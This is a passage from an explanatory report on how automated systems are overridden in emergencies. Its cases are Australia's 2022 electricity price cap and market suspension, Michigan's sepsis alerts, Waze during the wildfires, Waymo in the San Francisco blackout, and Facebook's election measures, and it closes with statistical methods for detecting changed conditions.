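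Generators began to withdraw offers on 10 June, as the totals approached the threshold. Queensland passed it at 6:50 pm on 12 June, and the 300-dollar cap took effect there. By 13 June, as more withdrew, generators were leaving 1,000 to 3,000 megawatts of available capacity out of the market. New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria passed the threshold that evening.

The cap spread partly because AEMO calculated the total from the prices the software would have set without a cap. Each withdrawal raised that uncapped price, often to 15,100 dollars, even though nobody paid it. When New South Wales exported power to capped Queensland, its generators received a capped price while its total kept climbing. Shell and the generating company Delta Electricity later argued that no region other than Queensland would have reached the threshold if AEMO had counted the prices that generators actually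 received.

The same calculation made the cap very hard to lift. A region could return to normal pricing only when its total fell below the threshold, but the cap was driving away supply, which pushed the total up. By 15 June, Queensland's total exceeded 9.7 million dollars, about seven times the threshold.

The 300-dollar cap also gave large electricity users less reason to cut their consumption. On 10 June, before it applied, those in New South Wales and Victoria had cut their evening use by about 630 megawatts because power was so expensive. Victoria also lost supply from Tasmania on 14 June, when the operator of Tasmania's undersea cable made it unavailable for exports. The cap did not cover Tasmania, so the operator could lose money by carrying expensive Tasmanian power to Victoria, where the price was capped.

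### The operator takes over

AEMO could order generators to run, and by 14 June its orders covered close to 5,000 megawatts. Staff worked out most of these orders by hand and entered them into the dispatch software as extra constraints. Because reserves were so low and there were so many constraints, the software often could not satisfy them all. AEMO normally has to resolve such a conflict by hand once or twice a year, but it faced about 200 in three days.

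These failures hardly affected what anyone paid, because the price would have been 300 dollars anyway. But the rules required AEMO to know the uncapped price so that it could keep adding up the total. AEMO concluded that it could no longer run the market according to the rules, and suspended the market just after 2 pm on 15 June. Prices then came from a schedule published in advance, while AEMO planned generation a day ahead and told plants when to run.

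The suspension let the cap expire. Scheduled prices could not exceed 300 dollars, and a full week at that price adds up to only 604,800 dollars, so the weekly totals fell as the previous week's extreme prices dropped out. The cap ended in the last regions at 4 am on 23 June, and AEMO lifted the suspension at 2 pm the next day.

In between, the software was setting prices again while the market was still formally suspended. A program mishandled that combination and published prices of zero for the services that keep the grid's frequency stable. AEMO worried that the suppliers of those services would withdraw too. It found the fault within hours, but the incident shows why operators need to test the return from an override as well as the override itself.

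Nobody lost power involuntarily because of the shortage. AEMO said that without its orders and other measures, the shortfall could at times have reached about a third of winter peak demand.

### Compensation and a higher cap

Generators could claim compensation if the cap left them unable to cover their costs, so in principle none had to withdraw. But before June 2022 only one had made such a claim, in 2010. The AEMC did not finish deciding the claims from June 2022 until September 2024, when its awards came to 35.7 million dollars. Generators that waited for an order from AEMO could claim compensation under a separate scheme.

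AEMO's *June 2022 NEM Events* (2023) lists the other costs: about 82 million dollars for customers who had agreed to cut their consumption, 18 million for generators and pumped-storage plants that had followed orders, and 95 million for generators whose costs exceeded the suspension prices. With the AEMC's final awards, the total is about 231 million dollars. Electricity retailers paid most of it. In New South Wales, the costs known by June 2023 came to 54 dollars per megawatt hour used during the event.

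Energy Consumers Australia's *Submission to AEMC on amending the administered price cap* (2022) supported raising the cap and said it had not reduced prices. That claim is probably too strong, since buyers still paid much less than the uncapped price. But the uncapped price was so high partly because the cap had driven generators away, so the difference between the two prices doesn't measure the saving.

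Other groups wanted to keep the cap and improve compensation. Pacific Energy, a trading company, argued that paying a few expensive generators separately costs less than letting them set the price for everyone. The three-generator example supports this. If the most expensive generator needs 440 dollars per megawatt-hour to supply its 100 megawatts and the cap is 300, compensation costs 14,000 dollars an hour. Raising the price to 440 for all 900 megawatts costs buyers an extra 126,000 dollars an hour.

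The AEMC's *Amending the administered price cap* (2022) accepted that other problems had contributed but decided that the cap was too low. The AEMC reasoned that retailers can use contracts to protect themselves against high prices but not against compensation bills. It estimated that 3,500 to 5,900 megawatts of capacity had running costs of 300 to 600 dollars, and it doubled the cap to 600 dollars from 1 December 2022. When it recalculated the June prices with the higher cap, they reached 600 dollars only part of the time. But the hydroelectric company Snowy Hydro expected to lose 100 million dollars if the events of June happened again under the new cap.

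The increase was meant to last until June 2025, but the AEMC later extended it to June 2028. In April 2026 the AEMC Reliability Panel's *2026 RSSR*, a review of the market's settings, recommended keeping the cap for the four years after June 2028. The 600-dollar cap does not adjust with fuel prices, so another jump in the cost of gas could again leave it too low.

AEMO's *Guide to Administered Pricing* (2025) shows that under the July 2025 rules, the running total still used uncapped prices and the threshold was higher, at $1,823,600. After a request from Delta, the AEMC (2026) issued a determination on how AEMO should calculate the total.

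Australia's rules also include an override like the one in Texas. When AEMO has to disconnect customers, the software sets the price to the market maximum. But it applies the 600-dollar cap last, so if a region has already passed the seven-day threshold, the price during a blackout is at most 600 dollars. The owner of a generator that costs 700 dollars per megawatt hour to run would then expect to lose at least 100 dollars on each megawatt hour, unless they trusted the compensation scheme to make up the difference.

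## How are systems that allocate without prices overridden?

In Texas and Australia, everyone could see the disputed price. Software that allocates a nurse's attention, road space or a place near the top of a news feed has no such price, so people override it by changing the score that triggers an alert, the map of open roads, or the rule for when a car may cross a junction.

### Sepsis alerts in Michigan

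Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The alerts direct nurses and doctors to some patients over others, but staff start to ignore the alerts if there are too many.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the complaint against records from four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model produced 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients. Three weeks after the first case, it produced 1,363 a day among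 6,634 patients, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients, from errors the model made on COVID-19 patients, or from both. Finlayson and co-authors, whom Wong and colleagues cite, discussed the episode in 2021 as a case of dataset shift, another name for distribution shift.

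The study counted alerts without checking their accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were false. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

The pause was reasonable because doctors and nurses could still diagnose sepsis without the software, and no early-warning system had been shown to improve patients' outcomes reliably. The hospital could instead have raised the alert threshold, keeping alerts for the highest scores. But that works only if the model still ranks patients correctly, and the staff had reason to doubt that it did.

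The pause could probably have come sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had reached 15% by the third week, so a weekly count might have prompted a review before the nurses' complaints did.

Too many alerts remain a problem in ordinary times. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital stays. The new version separated patients with and without sepsis fairly well, but a low share of its alerts were right. This can happen because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. It catches 80% of the cases, but only about 30% of its alerts are right. The study advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients and plan how to silence alerts.

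### Empty roads near a fire

A navigation app divides the road network into segments and looks for the route with the shortest total travel time:

choose route *r* to minimise the sum of *d*/*v* over its segments

where *d* is a segment's length and *v* is the speed the app expects there. Suppose a jammed freeway offers 12 kilometres at 12 kilometres an hour, which takes an hour, and a canyon road offers 16 kilometres at 48, which takes 20 minutes. The app picks the canyon. If residents have just fled the canyon because of a fire, the road is emptier than ever and looks even better.

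In December 2017, as wildfires burned around Los Angeles, drivers complained that navigation apps were sending them toward the fires. KREM's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) explained that Waze, which Google owns, diverts drivers from traffic jams to quieter streets, even streets that people have evacuated. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reported that on Wednesday 6 December the police advised drivers to be careful with such apps near the fires. Users of Google Maps and Apple Maps had similar trouble.

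The evidence is mostly drivers' posts and the police warning, neither of which shows how often it happened. Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017) noted that the police did not allege a systematic fault.

Waze overrode its routing by removing dangerous road segments from the app's choices. By Thursday, it had worked with the city's transport department and its own users to mark 110 closures and 16 shelters, according to a company post quoted in International Business Times' *Waze, Google Maps Send California Residents Straight Into Wildfires* (2017). A spokeswoman told Carrier Management (2017) the same day that about 150 road segments were closed. The fires moved so fast that Waze struggled to keep its map up to date.

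A closure can also do harm if it applies in both directions, because people still in the canyon need the road to get out. Ideally the app would stop sending drivers in but keep guiding residents out.

In 2020 Google Maps began showing fire boundaries drawn from satellite data and warning people who were approaching a fire. But a driver can ignore a warning, and a fire boundary doesn't show which roads the police have closed. An app still needs reports from officials or drivers to show those closures.

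### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its driverless taxis there to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns to cross. But sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

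Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The table also includes the mayor's message, from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), and the public announcement, reported by Mission Local (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 pm | First dark traffic lights detected |
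| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| Shortly after 7:00 pm | Waymo announces the suspension |

The delay grew so quickly because the cars all needed the same few people. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute (the figures are invented). At 18 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 25, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer. Stopping to ask is cautious for a single car, but hundreds of cars doing it block the streets, much as trading firms' separate decisions to stop trading on 6 May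 2010 left the market without buyers.

Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops were due to ordinary congestion. In over 96% of all the stops, the car then drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.

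But a few badly placed cars can do serious harm. SFCTA also reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand.

Waymo had a telephone line for first responders, but the emergency overwhelmed that too. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that dispatchers made 31 calls to the line, according to Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency-management director. The mayor's texts to the chief executive became a substitute and continued for about three hours, long after the suspension, because stopping new rides did not move the cars already stuck.

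Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also disrupted mobile networks, and warned that an earthquake could be worse, cutting hundreds of cars off from remote help just as ambulances needed the roads.

Waymo has since added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks meant to catch a car's mistakes. The company told the commission that the blackout raised no safety issue that its current rulemaking needed to address.

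### California's emergency geofencing messages

California's legislature passed a law in 2024 that lets emergency workers order driverless cars out of an area, but it took effect only on 1 July 2026, six months after the blackout. FindLaw publishes the text as section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code.

Emergency dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may send an "emergency geofencing message" without a declaration from the mayor or governor. They can send it by any common means of communication. The message must identify the place by address, junction, coordinates or another customary method, and state the restriction's initial duration. On the night of the blackout, when a Waymo car was blocking the fire engine on the 900 block of Grant Avenue, a dispatcher could have told Waymo to keep its cars away from that block for the next two hours.

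Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the instruction, so a company can comply even if its cars are stuck in traffic there. An agency has to prepare in advance, because once an official gives notice of wanting to use the system, the company has 30 business days to supply the information needed to send messages.

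The law also covers single cars. Companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an emergency worker move it.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless-car permits, changed the rule for when the restriction ends while writing its regulations. An earlier version, shown as deleted text in California DMV (2026), would have banned driverless cars from the area until the agency that sent the message let them return. Under the final definition in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the restriction ends after the stated time unless an official extends it. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters had objected that the earlier wording went beyond the statute.

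Under the final rule, if a dispatcher expects a fire to last two hours and it lasts three, someone must remember to extend the restriction, whereas the earlier wording would have required someone to remember to lift it. Forgetting is more dangerous under the final rule, but it is less likely to leave streets closed to driverless cars for days. A company that violates a restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

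In December 2025 the law would probably have helped most with individual cars, since it would have entitled a dispatcher who waited 53 minutes to an answer within 30 seconds. An order covering the whole blackout could have made matters worse if officials had sent it after 5 pm, because hundreds of cars would have headed for the edge of the zone through dark junctions and many would have joined the queue for confirmation. The order could have worked at noon, but officials had little reason to send it then because the cars were still operating adequately.

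### The Fourth of July

Three days after the law took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic afterwards, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The city's transport agency also apologised for failures in public transport, so the cars were not the only cause. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, blamed Waymo in a letter to the city.

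Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that emergency workers' manual overrides had reportedly not worked as designed. He asked for a working override and proof that the cars can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, noted that he did not seem to be seeking a ban at major events. Waymo replied that it had successfully served many large events, including the Super Bowl.

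The geofencing law is poorly suited to a Fourth of July fireworks show because it defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", and the show is scheduled in advance. Officials could arguably use the law only after something had gone wrong, when many cars might be unable to leave.

For Fleet Week in October, the city kept Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of much of the waterfront and all of the Presidio, a large park, from the start. It had used such restrictions at other large events but never at Fleet Week, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. With a ban arranged in advance, no trapped car has to find its way out, but people are left without a ride. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that the ban could be only a short-term solution, since hospital staff and night workers still have to travel.

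San Francisco's fire department has collected 31 internal reports of incidents with driverless cars over several years. In July, Supervisor Connie Chan was preparing a fee for companies whose cars impede an emergency response (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). The federal road-safety regulator told companies to make changes by the end of that month (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026). On 28 July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed national standards (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

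### Facebook's "break the glass" measures

A social network allocates attention. Facebook's software scores each post by predicting how people will respond to it, then puts the highest-scoring posts near the top of the feed. Before the American election of November 2020, the company, now called Meta, prepared temporary changes it called "break the glass" measures. Guy Rosen, its vice-president for integrity, described them a year later in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021).

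One measure limited how widely Facebook distributed live videos that its software predicted might concern the election. Another let the software remove posts that it was less sure broke the rules, before any employee had looked at them. For example, the software might normally remove posts it estimates have at least a 95% chance of breaking the rules, but use a threshold of 80% in an emergency (both figures are invented). If 10,000 posts fall between the two thresholds, with an average chance of 88%, Facebook removes 8,800 more posts that break the rules and 1,200 more that don't. The number wrongly removed could be higher in an emergency, because the software learned its probabilities from calmer months.

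Facebook accepted that risk because a surge of posts could overwhelm its usual enforcement systems. It had arranged for its software to go ahead without a person, unlike Waymo, whose cars waited for one when the company faced the same kind of shortage in the blackout.

Facebook used signals such as spikes in reported posts to decide when to act. It turned some measures off gradually as those signals returned to earlier levels, and left many in place through Inauguration Day, 20 January 2021. It also made one lasting change that did not depend on a trigger. In late 2019, it began phasing out ranking models that promoted political and social posts that users were likely to share and others were likely to engage with.

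On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, later accused the company of switching protections off too soon after the election. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how the company had handled one part of its election plan, and said responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them. That is a fair point about guilt, but it doesn't settle whether keeping the measures on would have slowed the spread of calls to violence. Outsiders can't use his account to check, because it doesn't list which measures had ended before 6 January.

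In May 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked the company to publish a crisis policy. Meta later adopted a Crisis Policy Protocol. After a dispute over a video of a Brazilian general's speech, the Board asked Meta to name its other protocols for elections and high-risk events and explain their aims and how they differ. Meta agreed to do part of this, according to its *Video of Brazilian General's Speech*.

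According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the Board has also asked for a way, under the crisis protocol, to quickly assign staff to find misinformation that could lead to imminent violence. It wants Meta to look for such posts itself instead of depending on outside partners to report them. Meta still largely decides when to use its emergency measures, except where European law lets regulators demand such measures from the largest platforms.

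### What was ready beforehand

| Case | Prepared alternative | Channel for warnings | Who could switch | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | Diagnosis without alerts | Nurses' reports | The hospital | 3–4 weeks after the first COVID-19 patient |
| Waze, 2017 | Closing roads on the map | City transport department and drivers | Waze | Many closures marked by the day after the police warning |
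| Waymo, 2025 | Four-way stops, sometimes with human confirmation | A telephone line that jammed | Waymo | 55 minutes after requests surged |
| Facebook, 2020 | Temporary limits on posts and videos | Internal signals, such as reported posts | Facebook | Measures prepared before the election |

The times are only roughly comparable, because each count starts from a different kind of event. Still, a good alternative does not guarantee a quick switch. Michigan had the easiest alternative, since its hospital staff could work without the alerts, but it acted only after alert numbers had risen for weeks.

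In every case the operator controlled the override, even when someone outside knew more about the danger. The Los Angeles police could close a street but could not remove it from Waze's map, and San Francisco's dispatchers knew where the fire engines were going but had to ask Waymo to move its cars. California's geofencing law changes this by letting people at the scene issue the geofencing order.

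Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights, a telephone line and managers who could suspend the service, yet its cars still blocked fire engines. The rule and the telephone line relied on staff who could not answer everyone at once. California's new regulations require companies to describe how they test their incident plans, such as by simulation or dry run. A drill with one stuck car would probably have gone well in San Francisco, so a useful test would have hundreds of cars request help while dispatchers try to get through.

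## How can software detect that conditions have changed?

A program that counted Michigan's sepsis alerts might have raised an alarm before the nurses did. Such a program monitors a stream of readings and raises an alarm when they stop looking normal. Setting a higher threshold of evidence for an alarm reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, the time between a change in conditions and the alarm.

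### Adding up the evidence

The simplest rule checks each reading by itself. A ride-hailing company might raise an alarm whenever requests in a district exceed their average by three standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a reading and the average). This rule catches a huge jump immediately but often misses a moderate one that persists, because it checks only the latest reading.

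In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method now called the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*

Here *x*ₜ is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations above or below the normal level for that time of day and week. The test subtracts a small allowance, *k*, from every reading, so in normal times the total keeps falling back to zero. Only a run of high readings can raise it above the threshold, *h*.

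Suppose a district normally gets 40 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. In the fourth minute, average demand jumps by two standard deviations, to 60.

| Minute | Requests | *x* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 49 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 59 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 53 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 67 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 61 | 2.1 | 6.4 (alarm) |

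The alarm comes on the fourth reading after the jump. No single minute reached 70 requests, so the three-standard-deviation rule would have raised no alarm.

With these settings, finding a jump of two standard deviations also takes about four readings on average (4.01), and a false alarm comes about once in 931 readings. These figures come from the software company SAS's standard table of run lengths, which are the average numbers of readings before an alarm. For a threshold of 4, SAS's figures agree with run lengths from 1982 that Knoth reproduces in *xcusum.arl*, the manual page of a statistical program.

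The best allowance is half the jump that the designer most wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, credits George Moustakides with the proof, from 1986, that no other test with equally rare false alarms finds a jump of that size sooner. An allowance of 0.5 is therefore tuned to a jump of one standard deviation, and a company worried about jumps of two should use 1. SAS's table gives the cost of each choice, in readings:

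| *k* | *h* | Between false alarms | To find a jump of 2 | To find a jump of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 4.0 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2,553 | 4.7 | 51 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,963 | 3.8 | 118 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5,341 | 4.3 | 200 |

Moving from the first row to the third shortens the delay in detecting a large jump and reduces false alarms, but a small change takes three times as long to detect.

### A thousand districts at once

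If software raises one false alarm in every 931 readings, a district checked every minute will have one about every fifteen and a half hours. A company that checks 1,000 districts each minute will get 1,000 ÷ 931, or about 1.07, false alarms a minute, which is more than 1,500 a day. If the company also tests for sudden falls in demand, the number doubles.

Raising the threshold helps more than one might expect. Bourazas gives an approximation, due to David Siegmund, for the average number of readings between false alarms:

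*L* ≈ (e^(2*k*(*h* + 1.166)) − 2*k*(*h* + 1.166) − 1) / 2*k*²

The threshold is in the exponent, so raising it by a fixed amount multiplies the time between false alarms but adds only a fixed amount to the delay. To get one false alarm a day from 1,000 districts, the company needs *L* to be 1.44 million, which takes a threshold of about 6.3 when *k* = 1. Replacing *k* in the same formula with *k* minus the size of the jump gives a delay of about seven minutes for a jump of two standard deviations. The company has cut its false alarms from 1,500 a day to one, and it detects such a jump three minutes later than before.

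The stricter test avoids even that delay in a large emergency. If an attack quadruples requests from 40 a minute to 160, the reading is 12 standard deviations above normal, and the test raises the alarm in the first minute. Even a three-minute delay is short compared with the 22 minutes between the first police warning and Uber's switch-off during the London Bridge attack.

These calculations assume that each reading is independent of the one before, but ride requests are not, because if it is raining at 6:00, it is usually still raining at 6:01. Bourazas applies a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings to data in which half of each deviation carries over into the next reading, and gets one every 38 readings. The usual remedy is to forecast each reading from the previous ones and run the test on the forecasting errors, but that requires a good forecast. Rain also falls on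 many districts at once, so alarms would cluster.

A change in volatility can also set off a test designed to detect changes in the average. In another of Bourazas's examples, the average stays the same while the standard deviation doubles, and the gap between alarms falls from 200 readings to about 15. South Korea's sidecar went off so often in 2026 for a similar reason. Measuring price moves against recent volatility would have triggered it less often, but it would also have treated a very turbulent year as normal, which a regulator may especially want an emergency trigger to avoid.

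### Probabilities, regimes and distributions

A Bayesian method gives a probability instead of CUSUM's yes or no, and an operator can weigh that probability against the downsides of acting. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method for estimating how long ago conditions last changed. The program keeps a list of possible answers (one reading ago, two readings ago and so on) with a probability for each. When a new reading arrives, it shifts probability towards the answers that would have predicted that reading best. It also reserves some probability for a change having just happened.

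If changes come once in 250 readings on average, and a reading arrives that is 50 times as likely after a change as before one, the odds of a change are 50 to 249, a probability of about 17%. If the next reading is equally surprising, the probability rises to about 91%. The method therefore needs no separate rule to avoid treating a single odd reading as a change. Its forecasts also become less certain just after a change, when it has little new data.

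The method assumes that readings between one change and the next are independent of each other, and that conditions after a change are unrelated to those before it. Someone must also specify in advance how often changes occur. Adams and MacKay assumed an average of one every 250 trading days when they applied the method to American share prices from 1972 to 1975. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often missile attacks or grid failures occur.

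The economist James Hamilton's 1989 regime-switching model allows conditions to return to an earlier state. He treated the American economy as moving back and forth between expansion and recession, and estimated from the data how likely it was to be in each. A ride-hailing company could model normal and storm conditions the same way. If past storms had a 10% chance of ending in any given hour, the model would predict an average of ten hours for a new one, and it could use data on what drivers did in earlier storms. But the company would have to specify the number of regimes, and the model assumes that each looks the same whenever it returns. A model with only these two regimes would have to classify a first air raid as either normal or storm conditions.

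In their simple forms, all these methods track one number at a time. A test for distribution shift compares a whole batch of recent data with a reference batch from normal times, so it can detect that passengers are travelling to different places even if their number has not changed. Applied to trip lengths, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of trips in each batch that are shorter than one kilometre, two kilometres and so on, and finds the largest gap between the batches at any distance. The population stability index, which banks use for credit scoring, sorts the data into bins and adds up the differences between the two batches in each bin.

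Such tests need enough data to avoid false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five of them for 30 simulated days on census records that did not change. With 50 records a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 it did so on 29, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. Small samples cause false alarms because 50 records in ten bins average only five per bin, and chance alone will often change a bin's count to three or seven.

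The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did far better, with false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. That figure probably understates the true rate, since a test with a 5% threshold should produce one or two false alarms in 30 days by chance. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, meant to correct for testing many variables, cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed tables list identical counts with and without it. The finding about small batches is easier to trust because it follows from the arithmetic. A low false-alarm count is not enough to show that a detector works. One of the detectors with the fewest false alarms rarely detected anything, including the changes that Singh introduced on purpose.

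*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches of satellite and aerial images generally improved detection but took longer to collect and process. A district with 40 requests a minute would need five minutes to collect 200 records, and a village might need all day.

### What recent trials on deployed models found

A company usually cares more about whether its model is making worse decisions than about whether its data have changed. Measuring that directly requires the right answers, which often arrive late. For example, the predictions of a hospital model that forecasts death within two weeks can't be checked for two weeks.

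Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried to detect changed conditions without knowing whether a model's predictions were correct. They used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and looked for changes in the predictions themselves. When they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, they detected no shift, because averaging over so long a period hid the emergency. When they moved a 14-day window through the same period, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

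The other alarms in the Toronto study were not caused by emergencies. One hospital changed how often it ran two kinds of blood test, which produced detectable shifts and made the model noticeably worse for some patients, including those with respiratory disease. An alarm can therefore correctly signal that the data have changed, and even that the model has become less accurate, when there is no crisis. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals replaced a heart test with a more sensitive version.

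*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to limit false alarms. CUSUM always raises a false alarm eventually. With this method, the operator sets a limit on the chance of ever raising one, however long the monitoring runs (25% in most of the paper's experiments). The method combines a few examples whose answers people have checked with many whose answers another model has guessed, and uses the checked ones to correct for errors in the guesses.

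| Experiment | Average error passes the limit | Alarm, new method | Alarm, checked answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A third method, which used no checked answers, never raised an alarm in the image experiment. The guarantee is valuable, but the alarm is slow. In the language-model experiment, it came 300 steps after the harder questions began at step 200, which would be five hours if each step were a minute of ride requests. Part of the delay arises because Zhang and colleagues monitored the average error since monitoring began, and a long period of low error keeps that average down after a recent failure. The method is much better suited to deciding whether to retrain a model than to deciding whether to cap fares tonight.

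Routine monitoring of AI is rare even in medicine, where much of the research on it takes place. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several research projects that use CUSUM and related methods to monitor medical AI, but few reports of monitoring in daily operation.

### A concert and an attack

An attack on Madison Square Garden could cause the same jump in demand for rides as the end of the 2015 concert there, at the same hour and in the same streets. A better statistical test would detect either jump sooner, but it still would not show whether the cause was an attack or a concert.

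Suppose a city has 500 sudden surges a year from concerts, football matches and storms, and one from an attack (all the figures here are invented). If the surges look alike, the chance that a given surge comes from an attack is 1 in 501, or 0.2%, and looking at the data doesn't change it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about deployed models in general, that a change in a model's inputs does not by itself identify the source of the change.

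More internal data can help software narrow down the cause of a surge in ride demand. A calendar of events explains most surges caused by concerts. Drivers tend to head towards a stadium when an event ends, but would probably log off or turn away near gunfire. However, drivers also avoid floods and roadworks, and a calendar could not distinguish an attack at a concert from the usual surge when a concert ends.

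A signal from outside is much stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose an official alert follows 90% of attacks within a few minutes and coincides with only 1 in 1,000 harmless surges. With one attack and 500 harmless surges a year, an average of 0.9 attacks and 0.5 harmless surges a year would have an alert, so a surge with an alert has a 64% chance of being an attack. If a second source of the same quality confirms the alert, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance rises to 99.9%. If the second source only copies the first, the chance stays at 64%.

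The company must also decide how to combine the signals. If it acts only when the internal alarm and the outside signal agree, it has to wait for the slower of the two. If it acts on either one, it responds sooner but also responds to false alarms from both.

### Alerts, headlines and messages

Official alerts are the easiest signal for software to use because each has a time, a place and a known sender. But they can be wrong. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. More often, no alert covers the event, as when a power cut stops the Kyiv metro on a night without an air raid.

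News covers more kinds of trouble but is much messier. *The Course of News Events* (2026), which matches news reports to a database of disasters, reports that articles do not always name the exact place, and that misspellings and variant names are frequent. Distant events may also take longer to reach the headlines. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025), Britain's Health Security Agency uses language models to scan the world's news for outbreaks. The models are also used to identify articles about the same event, so that copies of one story are not counted as separate confirmations.

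Messages from the public can reveal a change even earlier. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, a study of posts about eye infections, explains that a small outbreak may never produce enough posts to be detected by counting them, but the content of a single post can reveal it. Similarly, one passenger's message that someone is shooting at the station can reveal an emergency. In an earlier study by the same team, GPT-4's estimates of whether posts indicated an outbreak correlated at 0.60 with those of human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

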